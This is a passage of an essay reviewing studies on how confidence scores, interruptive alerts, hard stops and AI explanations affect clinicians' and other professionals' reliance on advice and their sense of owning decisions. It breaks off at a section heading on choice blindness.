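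These findings suggest that a score supports judgment best when a low value sends the professional back to evidence that she can assess for herself, such as the pills or the scan. It is closer to a replacement when she has no time or means to check and can only do what the colour suggests. (A system could also withhold its uncertain answers altogether, but she would then lose the ones that were right.)

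### Disagreement, trust and ownership

The pharmacists' decisions to accept or reject bottles are the most direct evidence of their willingness to disagree with the advice. Those who saw the histogram overrode wrong advice about 86% of the time, compared with 81% in the black-box group. They also overrode right advice more often, about 5% of the time compared with 3%. Because right advice was much more common than wrong advice, the extra overrides of right advice added more errors than the extra overrides of wrong advice prevented.

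After each bottle, the pharmacists learned whether their decision had been correct and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100. By the end, those who saw the histogram trusted the AI more, although they had disagreed with it more often. The difference in trust was significant only because Kim and colleagues used a one-sided test, which tests for a difference in just the predicted direction. When the AI approved a misfilled bottle, trust fell further if the histogram was present, perhaps because an error seems worse when the system looked certain. In ordinary work, pharmacists would rarely get such immediate feedback, so they would have fewer chances to learn how far to trust a green bar.

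The physician trial provides less evidence about disagreement. According to a copy of its registration on Syfrah (2026), the main outcome was a score for the quality of each diagnosis and its supporting reasons. The most accurate final diagnosis earned 18 points, and each plausible alternative earned one. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, so the score alone cannot show whether a physician who avoided a planted error rejected ChatGPT's answer or never opened it.

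Neither trial's listed outcomes include felt responsibility or decision ownership. The effect of a confidence score on ownership may vary from case to case. If ownership depends partly on effort and knowledge of the case, a diagnosis could feel more like the physician's own when a red light makes her re-examine the evidence, and less like her own when a green light lets her move on. These effects might cancel out in an average over all her cases, so researchers would need to ask about ownership after each case and compare the answers by colour.

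A confidence score could also change how well following the advice protects a physician from blame. Advice marked 55% confident would be a weaker defence than advice marked 98%, so she might override low-confidence advice even when she agrees with it.

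## Alerts that interrupt, block or demand a reason

A physician can ignore a confidence score, but an alert can require a response. Some alerts close with a click, others require a reason, and the strictest block an order until another person approves it. Each added requirement makes the advice harder to override, but a physician may follow the advice just to avoid calling for approval, without agreeing with it.

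The main clinical trials tested alerts that apply fixed rules, such as warning a doctor who orders two particular drugs together, rather than alerts that report a statistical prediction. They mainly measured what clinicians ordered, which shows whether clinicians relied on the alerts but not whether they felt responsible for their decisions or saw them as their own.

### From a display to a hard stop

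Suppose the blood-clot program estimates a 60% risk and the emergency physician wants to discharge the patient anyway. The hospital could build the program in any of these ways.

| Design | What she must do to discharge the patient | What the record could show afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Passive display | Nothing | That the estimate was on the screen |
| Alert she can dismiss (soft stop) | Close the window | That she closed it |
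| Required reason | Choose or type a reason | Her reason, under her name |
| Hard stop with outside approval | Persuade a colleague to lift the block | Who lifted it |

*Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study with prescribers and hospital administrators, describes another way to give advice, the pre-filled default. For example, the order form might already contain a three-day supply of an opioid, which the prescriber can change. Because a default doesn't interrupt the prescriber, she may follow it without noticing that she has received advice.

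Studies define "hard stop" differently. The North Carolina study applies the term to any alert that the prescriber must respond to before moving on, which would include alerts that require a reason. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, use it only for alerts that prevent an action or allow it only if a third party overrides the block. The distinction matters for ownership because a physician who has to type a reason still makes the decision alone, but one who needs a colleague's approval does not.

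### A nearly hard stop for two drugs

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania used to telephone clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians kept ordering both. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a randomised trial of a stricter approach. They and their colleagues had published the trial in 2010.

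The trial began in August 2006 at two hospitals and involved nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly residents (doctors still in training). Half received the new alert, and the other half received only the usual phone call from a pharmacist.

Clinicians saw an alert that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Its instructions for anyone ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic were to stop the antibiotic, after which the order would go through. A clinician who urgently needed the antibiotic had to contact the pharmacy. The researchers called this a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could also bypass it without a pharmacist by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia.

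The desired response was to go ten minutes without reordering the drug. Clinicians did this after 57.2% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared in the control group. Strom and Schinnar report that clinicians with the alert were 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is the reduction in the adjusted odds. The unadjusted reordering rate was about half as high with the alert (42.8%) as without it (86.5%).

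That is still a large effect, although it weakened. The share of desired responses was highest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the groups still differed at the end.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of blocking, because the control group saw no alert. Some clinicians may have changed their minds just because a warning appeared while they were writing the order. A companion trial, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), tested alerts about prescribing warfarin with a common class of painkillers. Clinicians who had to respond to the alert did no better than those who saw a passive one. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.22, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 2.16, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. Requiring a response may therefore add little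 unless the alert also blocks the order, though the two trials involved different drugs.

### Why the trial stopped early

The researchers checked monthly for delays in necessary treatment and found four in the group with the alert. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it to prevent infection. Two others waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm as a result.

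The university's review board, which oversees research ethics, nevertheless considered the delays serious enough to end the trial in February 2007, about a month early. The board had originally been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

The 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, so the four delays mean that about one patient in 13 had a necessary treatment delayed or missed. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that they cannot say whether the benefits outweighed this harm. They counted orders, and finding out how many patients bled after receiving both drugs would have required a further review of medical records.

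The wording of the alert may have contributed. It described an exception for clinicians who urgently needed the antibiotic, but not for those who needed to start warfarin in a patient who had to stay on the antibiotic. Those clinicians could still telephone the pharmacy, but the instruction in the alert was to stop the antibiotic.

Alerts without a hard stop can have unintended effects too. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. It also mentions a study in which surgical-site infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery.

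### A reason in the patient's record

A hospital can discourage an order without blocking it. Meeker, Linder and colleagues tested three ways to do this with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles (*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, 2016). They looked at prescriptions for colds, acute bronchitis and flu, which antibiotics usually do not help.

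The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013), explains how the required justification worked. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses, an alert summarised the guideline and prompted her for a reason if she still wanted to prescribe. She had to write the reason herself, as the software offered no ready-made options. The alert also displayed a warning that her reason would enter the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If she left the box empty, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If she cancelled the antibiotic, nothing appeared in the record.

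A second intervention gave clinicians a list of alternatives to antibiotics, such as treatments for symptoms. A third was a regular email that compared clinicians with the 10% of their peers who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics. Those outside this group read "You are not a top performer". The researchers randomly assigned each practice to one of the eight combinations of the three interventions, including none, so many clinicians received more than one.

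| Intervention | Prescribing rate at the start | Rate at month 18 | Change compared with control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 (−7.8 to 0.1) |
| Required justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) |

The last column subtracts the control group's fall of 11 points. The required justification and the comparison with peers had statistically significant effects, while the suggested alternatives did not.

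The Schaeffer Center (2016), a health policy centre where several of the researchers worked, attributes the entire 77% fall, from 23.2% to 5.2%, to the justification prompt. That overstates the prompt's effect, because prescribing also fell by 46% in practices with no intervention. All the clinicians had agreed to join a study of antibiotic prescribing, and the researchers had asked them to complete a short course on the guidelines. Either could have made them more careful.

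Prescribing can also change a lot for other reasons. In a smaller pilot of the same interventions, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the prescribing rate for these illnesses fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but the researchers found no significant relationship between the fall and any of the interventions.

Clinicians might also avoid the measure by changing the diagnosis they record. A patient whose cold is recorded as "sinusitis" no longer counts towards the main outcome. In the pilot, however, prescribing across all respiratory diagnoses also fell, from 38.7% to 24.2%, so relabelling cannot explain the whole decline there.

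### Removing a choice or attaching a name to it

The warfarin alert took part of the decision away from the clinician. The hospital had decided in advance that the combination was unacceptable, and in most cases a clinician who disagreed had to raise it with a pharmacist. If she gave up, she might reasonably say that the hospital had made the decision, even though the remaining orders were in her name.

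The antibiotic prompt left the decision with the clinician and made it more visible. Suppose she types that the patient has a weak immune system and has been getting worse for ten days. She had to work out why this patient is an exception, and anyone who later questions the prescription will know the reasoning was hers. The prompt may therefore strengthen both parts of ownership, her sense that the judgment is her own and that she has to answer for it.

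But she can also cancel the antibiotic just to avoid writing the note, even if she still believes the patient needs it. She has then followed advice she rejects, and the record doesn't show that she disagreed. The prompt also requires a reason only for overriding the advice, so nobody has to explain following it when it is wrong for a particular patient.

Persell and colleagues expected the prompt to work because it shows clinicians what good practice is, exposes their decisions to their colleagues' judgment, and makes not prescribing the easier, default choice. They add that people treat a default as a reference point and tend to regret a bad outcome more when they actively chose the option that led to it. McLaughlin and Spiess's model of recommendations relies on a similar idea.

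The Schaeffer Center credits both the brief pause and the prospect of social accountability, but the trial cannot separate their effects. The emails comparing clinicians with their peers reduced prescribing by about five points without interrupting any orders, which suggests that a pause is not essential. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomised trials, found more consistent results for accountability and feedback than for digital tools on their own.

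Researchers could test directly whether accountability reduces prescribing by giving all clinicians the same text box but telling half of them that the software will delete what they type. If prescribing fell equally in both groups, the pause or the effort of typing would be the more likely cause. If it fell more among clinicians whose reasons stayed in the record, accountability would be contributing. Researchers could also ask clinicians who cancelled a prescription whether they had changed their minds.

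### One permitted action and a crashed drone

Blocking may affect felt responsibility most when it leaves only one option. Evidence for this comes from the drone experiment that Faas and colleagues first reported in 2024, in which an AI system limited participants to six, four, two or one action. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports how responsible the same 274 people felt for a crash. They were not clinicians or professional overseers, and presumably had little experience of flying drones.

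In the first nine rounds, the AI left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action crashed the drone, so even participants who could choose only the action the AI had approved lost it. Participants then rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

People who could select only one action felt significantly less responsible than those who could select two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about how it came about. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four and six actions.

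Faas and colleagues give test statistics and charts rather than average ratings. A rough calculation from the statistics suggests that the number of selectable actions accounted for about 36% of the variation in ranked responsibility ratings, compared with about 14% for perceived autonomy in the 2024 report. Restricting the options seems to have affected responsibility more than autonomy, though the researchers measured responsibility only once, straight after a crash.

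It is less clear whether participants shifted the responsibility to the developer or the AI system. Their ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between groups. According to the paper's summary, neither did their ratings of the AI system's responsibility, but the results section reports a significant difference between people with one action and people with six. Participants may therefore have attributed some of the lost responsibility to the system and some to no one.

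No participant could have prevented the final crash. Those with several options still felt more responsible, probably because they thought another action might have worked. Feeling responsible evidently depended on having a choice, even one that could not change the outcome. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering pseudo-choices, which make people feel responsible without giving them real power to prevent harm. Participants could also decline every action, but they rarely did, even in the group with one option (22 times in about 700 decisions).

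The warfarin alert was less restrictive than the AI in the one-action group. A clinician who could not order one antibiotic could often choose another, much like a participant with two or four selectable actions. Judging by the drone evidence, she might feel almost as responsible as before. Her situation would be closer to that of the one-action group if no other antibiotic would work and she could not reach the pharmacy.

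Clinicians also differ from the participants, so the comparison is uncertain. A physician has a professional duty to the patient and can call a colleague or delay the decision, while the participants had seven seconds and lost only a simulated drone. A physician whose treatment is blocked might feel more responsible than the participants did, or much angrier at having to answer for someone else's rule.

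### Alert fatigue

If a hospital adds an alert for every possible risk, clinicians may stop reading them. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, describe how large numbers of alerts can lead clinicians to override important warnings along with unimportant ones, which is known as alert fatigue. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts.

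An invented example shows how a more sensitive program can help fewer patients. Of 1,000 emergency patients, 20 have a blood clot. The hospital can choose between two settings for the program:

- The sensitive setting produces 200 alerts, which include 18 of the 20 patients with clots.
- The strict setting produces 56 alerts, which include 14 of them.

The strict setting can lead physicians to respond to more patients with clots, even though the sensitive setting looks safer. If physicians properly consider all 56 alerts under the strict setting but only half of the 200 under the sensitive one, they will respond to 14 patients with clots under the strict setting and about nine under the sensitive one.

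A high override rate does not prove fatigue, however. Under the sensitive setting, 182 of the 200 alerts (91%) are false alarms, and a physician with perfect judgment would override all 182. To detect fatigue, researchers have to check whether clinicians override important alerts as readily as trivial ones.

Hospitals do not always check whether their alerts are effective. In *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems*, 17 hospital staff answered a question about how effective their alerts were. Eight answers were negative, seven neutral and two positive. One person complained of "click fatigue" and of alerts about drugs that patients no longer took, but none of the participants offered evidence for their assessment.

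Fatigue also makes overrides weaker evidence of independent judgment. A physician who closes an alert without reading it has not disagreed with the advice. The log may show 30 overrides in a shift even though she formed an opinion about only two or three of the alerts.

Stricter alerts would force her to respond but would not give her more time to think. If every one of the 200 alerts required a phone call, she might order scans just to get through the shift. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a review of attempts to reduce unnecessary care, found favourable results in only 12 of 28 studies of alerts, so interrupting clinicians does not reliably change what they do.

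### Why a stock reason may record no judgment

Typing a reason takes time, so software often offers a menu of reasons, such as "benefit outweighs risk" or "will monitor patient". A busy physician can choose the top one without considering whether it is true. She has then explained nothing, and the hospital may mistake her click for a considered decision to override the alert.

A stock reason can also leave a clinician answerable for something she never thought. If she clicks "will monitor patient" just to close the window and the patient later bleeds, the record contains a preset promise in her name. She is more accountable to others, but the judgment is no more her own than if she had closed the alert without giving a reason.

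Randomizing the order of the reasons in the menu would help show whether physicians choose whichever entry is at the top. If they did, their reasons would depend more on the menu than on the patients.

Clinicians do not always use a stock reason as an easy way past an alert. The warfarin alert accepted one stock reason, that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular pneumonia. Clinicians gave it for only seven alerts in the whole trial, although it was much quicker than telephoning a pharmacist. Perhaps they rarely misused it because it was a specific claim that anyone could check against the patient's record, whereas "benefit outweighs risk" is much harder to disprove.

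Free text does not guarantee a thoughtful reason either, because a clinician can type a single letter or paste the same sentence every time. Kentucky judges needed to say only "flight risk". The antibiotic prompt made a careless answer more embarrassing, because colleagues might read it in the patient's record.

### Blocking because of a prediction

The rule behind the warfarin alert at least relied on a known fact, that the clinician had ordered both drugs. A prediction is uncertain, and a hard stop enforces it only when the professional disagrees. The prediction may be less accurate in those cases than it is overall.

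Suppose 100 patients each have an estimated clot risk of 60%, and the estimate is calibrated, so 60 of them have a clot. Without an alert, the physician would scan 80 of them, 56 of whom have a clot. She would discharge the other 20 because she has noticed something reassuring that the program did not use, and only four of them have a clot. A hard stop changes what happens only to those 20 patients. It finds four more clots and adds 16 unnecessary scans. The risk among the patients it affects is therefore 20%, although the screen shows 60%.

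Finding four dangerous clots may justify sixteen scans, but the judgement would be different if the block delayed urgent treatment, as happened in Philadelphia. Blocking is therefore easiest to justify when following a wrong alert does little harm, or when a clinician with a valid reason to override the block can do so quickly at any hour.

If the alert required a reason instead, the physician could discharge the 16 patients without clots, but she could also discharge the four who have one. Requiring a reason would work better than a hard stop only if writing it helped her tell the two groups apart. A trial could test this by giving clinicians the same prediction as a passive display, a dismissible alert, a request for a reason or a hard stop. The researchers would need to record the clinicians' own risk estimates and ask whose decision each order was, because a physician who orders all 20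 scans under a hard stop may believe that only a few were necessary.

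## Explanations as a check on advice or as ready-made reasons

Some alerts require the clinician to write a reason herself, but an explanation gives her one. For example, the blood-clot program might show its 60% estimate with the words "recent surgery, fast heart rate, swollen left calf".

Supporters of explanations expect them to help professionals find errors. The emergency physician, for example, can discount the estimate if she knows that her patient's calf has been swollen since an old football injury. The FDA relies on the same expectation when it demands that clinicians be able to review the basis for advice.

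But an explanation could also give her reasons to repeat. She finds the three phrases convincing and orders the scan. If a colleague asks why, she mentions the surgery, the heart rate and the calf. She may sincerely regard these as her own reasons, although she never examined the calf.

If explanations help people find errors, people should follow wrong advice less often when it comes with an explanation. If explanations mainly supply reasons, people should follow both right and wrong advice more often, and feel more confident in their decisions without making better ones. Much more evidence exists on whether explanations help people find errors than on whether people think the reasons they use are their own or the system's.

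### Heatmaps of a biased model

In a 2023 trial in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a badly flawed model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports 572, but The Hospitalist describes two groups of 226 and 231 people, which add up to 457.

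The clinicians read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, clinicians assessed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as possible causes. They had no AI help with the first two cases. In the next six, they saw an AI model's rating of the three conditions, and about half of the clinicians also saw an explanation.

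Some ratings came from a model the researchers had trained to be reasonably accurate, and others came from models they had deliberately biased. One of the biased models rated pneumonia as very likely if the patient was 80 or older.

The explanations were heatmaps, which coloured the areas of the X-ray that most influenced the model. In a patient with pneumonia, the sound model's heatmap covered part of the left lung, a relevant area for the diagnosis. To produce the age bias, the researchers trained a model to predict age and presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heatmap highlighted bones outside the lungs, because bone density is a sign of age.

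| AI rating | Accuracy without heatmap | Accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI. Biased AI ratings lowered it by 11 points, and adding heatmaps recovered about two of those points, an improvement that AuntMinnieEurope reports was not statistically significant. If the heatmaps had led clinicians to recognise and ignore the biased ratings, their accuracy should have stayed close to 73%.

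To detect the age bias, a clinician had to notice the colour on the bones, remember that bone density changes with age, and conclude that the pneumonia rating really reflected the patient's age. Two-thirds of participants did not know that patients' demographics could systematically bias AI, so many had no reason to look for it.

Heatmaps are also limited as reasons, because they show which part of an image influenced a model's output but not what the model detected there. A coloured patch over the left lung could mean that the model detected pneumonia or fluid from heart failure. A clinician can reject a patch in an absurd place, but she cannot tell whether the diagnosis is right just because the patch is in a sensible one.

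The trial's main outcome was accuracy, so it does not show whether the clinicians who followed a biased rating thought they were reporting their own reading of the X-ray or the model's.

### Written reasons and radiologists' errors

Later evidence from clinicians is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen of these tested whether explanations changed clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and worsened in two.

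Results for wrong advice also conflicted. In two of the studies, clinicians trusted the AI less when its wrong advice came with an explanation, as expected if explanations expose errors. In three others, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

Language models can give reasons in sentences, which may be easier to check than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

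| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it and its explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 31% |
| Ranked list with justifications | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

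Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, but they repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw almost no explanation (last column). These similar rates do not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explaining a diagnosis helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4 made its mistakes on partly different cases in each format.

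Part of the benefit probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Radiologists' accuracy in those cases was 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the ranked list and 90% with the diagnosis alone. Radiologists using any form of AI did so well on these cases that the explanation had little room to help.

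### Seeing the prediction before the explanation

An explanation normally appears with its prediction, so it is hard to know which one changed a person's mind. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presented them one at a time. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 at each stage.

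| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. This is consistent with people using the explanation to support an answer they already had. However, every participant saw an explanation at the third stage, so their confidence might have risen because they had thought about the puzzle for longer. Comparing them with a group that reconsidered without an explanation would have shown how much of the rise came from the explanation.

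A second experiment, with 100 people and the same kind of puzzle, found no significant difference in accuracy between those who saw only the AI's answer and those who also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability of each option.

Explanations did much better with verbal logic problems from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ChatGPT-5's answers to questions chosen so that six in ten of those answers were right. People who also saw the model's written explanation were correct 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. The group that saw explanations followed right answers more often (89% compared with 63%) and also found the correct answer more often when the AI was wrong (48% compared with 28%).

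This is the clearest evidence here that explanations can work as a check. The people with explanations outperformed the model itself, which they could not have done by accepting all of its output. A likely reason is that the question contains everything needed to test a verbal argument. If the AI's explanation is that a conclusion follows from two statements, the reader can check it against those statements. A description of a visual pattern may be harder to check, and to check a heatmap on an X-ray, the reader needs to understand how the model works as well as lungs.

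Even so, people who were given explanations left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. They were answering test questions, with no patient or professional reputation at stake. Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy, confidence and trust, but not ownership.

### Trust and responsibility in price estimates

*Unveiling the hidden layer*, a 2026 paper by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues in *Decision Support Systems*, is more relevant to the question of responsibility. In its experiment, 200 people from an online panel judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They made an initial judgment, saw an AI system's classification and could then change their answer. For 102 of them, the screen also showed how features of the car had influenced the classification. The other 98 saw no explanation.

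The AI system was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that only half of its classifications in the experiment were right. Participants received no feedback on their answers. On average, each person changed one right answer to a wrong one and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones, so the advice slightly reduced the number of right answers.

After the 12 cars, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed. They also rated statements about its responsibility, such as "I feel that this outcome is largely due to the AI's estimation" and "The AI should get credit for most of what was accomplished on this task". These items measure how much responsibility people assign to the AI, but not how responsible they feel themselves. Someone could give the AI most of the credit for an answer and still feel fully responsible for it.

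Matschak and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how these perceptions were related to each other and to mistakes. In the table, "harmful changes" are changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

| Path | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing an explanation → perceived transparency | 0.19 | 0.006 |
| Perceived transparency → trust in the AI's competence | 0.80 | below 0.001 |
| Perceived transparency → responsibility assigned to the AI | 0.66 | below 0.001 |
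| Perceived transparency → harmful changes, directly | −0.26 | 0.045 |
| Trust in the AI's competence → harmful changes | 0.27 | 0.019 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI → harmful changes | 0.33 | below 0.001 |

Multiplying the estimates along a path gives the size of an indirect effect. The indirect effect of transparency through responsibility is 0.66 × 0.33, or about 0.22, and the one through trust is about 0.21. Adding these to the direct effect of −0.26 gives a total effect of about 0.17. People who found the system more transparent therefore made more harmful changes overall, but among people with similar levels of trust and similar views of the AI's responsibility, those who found it more transparent made fewer.

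No corresponding path to helpful changes, from a wrong answer to a right one, was significant on its own. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can persuade people to rely on AI without helping them see when they should.

The experiment provides much weaker evidence that explanations themselves shift responsibility. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanation, and its effect on perceived transparency was modest. The explanation's correlation with the responsibility people assigned to the AI was just 0.10, and its correlation with harmful changes was about the same. Both fall short of the roughly 0.14 needed for statistical significance in a sample of 200. The strong results come from comparing people who perceived the system differently and may have differed in other ways too.

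Participants also answered the questions about responsibility after finishing the task, so following the AI may have led to their ratings rather than the other way round. Someone who had changed four answers to match the AI's could accurately say that the outcome was "largely due to the AI's estimation". Researchers could partly resolve this by asking about responsibility before the last few cars and then counting how often people followed the AI on those cars.

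Explanations should weaken ownership if they shift credit to the system, but strengthen it, or at least the feeling of it, if people adopt the reasons given as their own. Matschak and colleagues' questions cannot distinguish people who adopted the AI's reasons from people who ignored them, because all the questions about responsibility concern the AI.

The researchers suggest safeguards including telling users that an explanation is only an approximation, having them record a judgment before they see it, and reminding them that they have the final say. Participants in this experiment had already made an initial judgment, and this did not prevent the harmful changes, though there might have been more without it. A reminder may also have little effect, since telling physicians that they were fully responsible barely changed their accuracy in Liu and Wu's study.

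They also suggest making users justify accepting the AI's explanation. That would correct an imbalance in the antibiotic prompt, which asked clinicians for a reason only when they overrode the advice. But users who must justify following the advice can copy the justification already on the screen.

### Agreeing with the decision but not the reasons

People can accept a decision but reject the reasons for it. In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, experts diagnosed five people who had Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or neither, then assessed an AI's predictions, which were all correct, and the reasons given for them. Experts accepted both the prediction and the reasons in 71% of responses. In another 14%, they accepted the prediction but considered the reasons wrong.

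Measuring only how often experts agreed with the AI would combine these groups into a single figure of 85%. But the experts in the 14% rejected the AI's reasons, so they must have had their own. They have a strong claim to own the diagnosis even though it matched the advice.

The opposite combination, in which a person likes the reasons but would make a different decision, appears in a study of everyday dilemmas. For Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people from an online panel first completed a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers, and chose which adviser they would ask. One dilemma was whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For a person who put family first, the replies would be:

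- Keep the family time, because being present matters to the children.
- Keep the family time, because refusing this job leaves you free for a bigger offer later.
- Take the promotion, because the extra money is how you will care for the children.

Participants most often chose the adviser that, like the third reply, appealed to their main value but recommended the opposite of what that value favoured. It received 40% of choices, and the other two advisers received about 30% each. Participants may have wanted a challenge from someone who understood what they cared about.

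This preference weakened when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, and they moved towards the adviser that matched both their values and the decision those values favoured. The share who wanted no adviser rose from 12% when the AI would only be consulted to 38% when it would act on their behalf.

The result suggests that people find advice appealing when it uses their own kind of reasons. A program might persuade two physicians to order the same scan by telling a cautious one that it would help avoid missing a clot, and one worried about crowding that it would allow faster discharge. Each could feel that the decision expressed her own priorities, even though the program had chosen the argument to suit her. Park and colleagues did not test this. Their participants chose whom to ask, and the study did not measure whether they followed the advice or adopted its reasons.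 The researchers also inferred the "opposite" decision from questionnaire scores, so some participants may have favoured it anyway.

### Adopting a reason or borrowing it

Professionals get many of their reasons from other people. A physician who orders a scan because of a textbook rule did not invent the rule, but the decision is no less hers. Owning a decision should not require coming up with every reason for it.

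How she uses the reason matters more. If the program lists a swollen calf, she can make that reason her own by measuring both legs, asking when the swelling began and deciding how much it adds to the case for a clot. She could also take the reason from the program unchecked and copy "swollen left calf" into her notes. Her notes would read the same in either case, and she might feel equally sure of them.

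One way to tell the difference is to ask what would happen if the reason turned out to be false. A physician who checked the calf should be able to say how much less likely a clot would be without the swelling. If a nurse then says the calf is normal and the physician orders the scan anyway, with no other reason to, the swelling was probably never her reason, and she may have been following the 60% all along.

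Matschak and colleagues point out that the kind of explanation they used approximates what a complex model does, and can be incomplete or misleading. A physician who repeats such an explanation to defend a decision could be giving a reason that played no part in her own judgment or in the program's advice.

Zeiser's emphasis on value judgments adds a further condition. After confirming that the calf is swollen, the physician still has to judge whether the resulting risk justifies a scan, and a list of symptoms does not determine that.

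Direct evidence of borrowing would come from professionals' own documents, such as clinical notes, hiring reasons or court rulings that repeat an AI system's wording. The studies described so far provide only hints:

- The judges in Esthappan's interviews who cited risk scores used them as outside support and did not present the tool's reasoning as their own.
- The hiring managers who received AI summaries from one of Surati and colleagues' recruiters could easily have taken their reasons for a hire from a summary, though nobody checked.
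- Park and colleagues cite research in which AI suggestions influenced what people wrote and the opinions they expressed, even though they had final approval of the text. That research was not about professionals explaining their decisions.

Everett and colleagues' physician trial may already contain better evidence. Some physicians wrote down their evidence for each diagnosis after reading GPT-4's answer, while others wrote a first version without it. If the first group mentioned the same findings as GPT-4 much more often than the second, some of their reasons probably came from GPT-4. In their published comparison, the researchers looked at copying in the other direction, from physicians to the AI.

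Giving the same reasons as a model would not prove that a physician had borrowed them, because a good physician and a good model should often notice the same symptoms. To test for borrowing, researchers could give 100 physicians a sound recommendation for a scan, with a rationale that mentions a previous blood clot found nowhere in the patient's record. If 30 of them wrote "previous clot" as a reason for the scan, those 30 had evidently not checked that detail against the record. The researchers could then ask all 100 whose reasoning the decision reflected. If the 30 answered "mine" as often as the others, physicians' feeling of ownership would be a poor guide to whether they had examined the reasons.

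### Choice blindness

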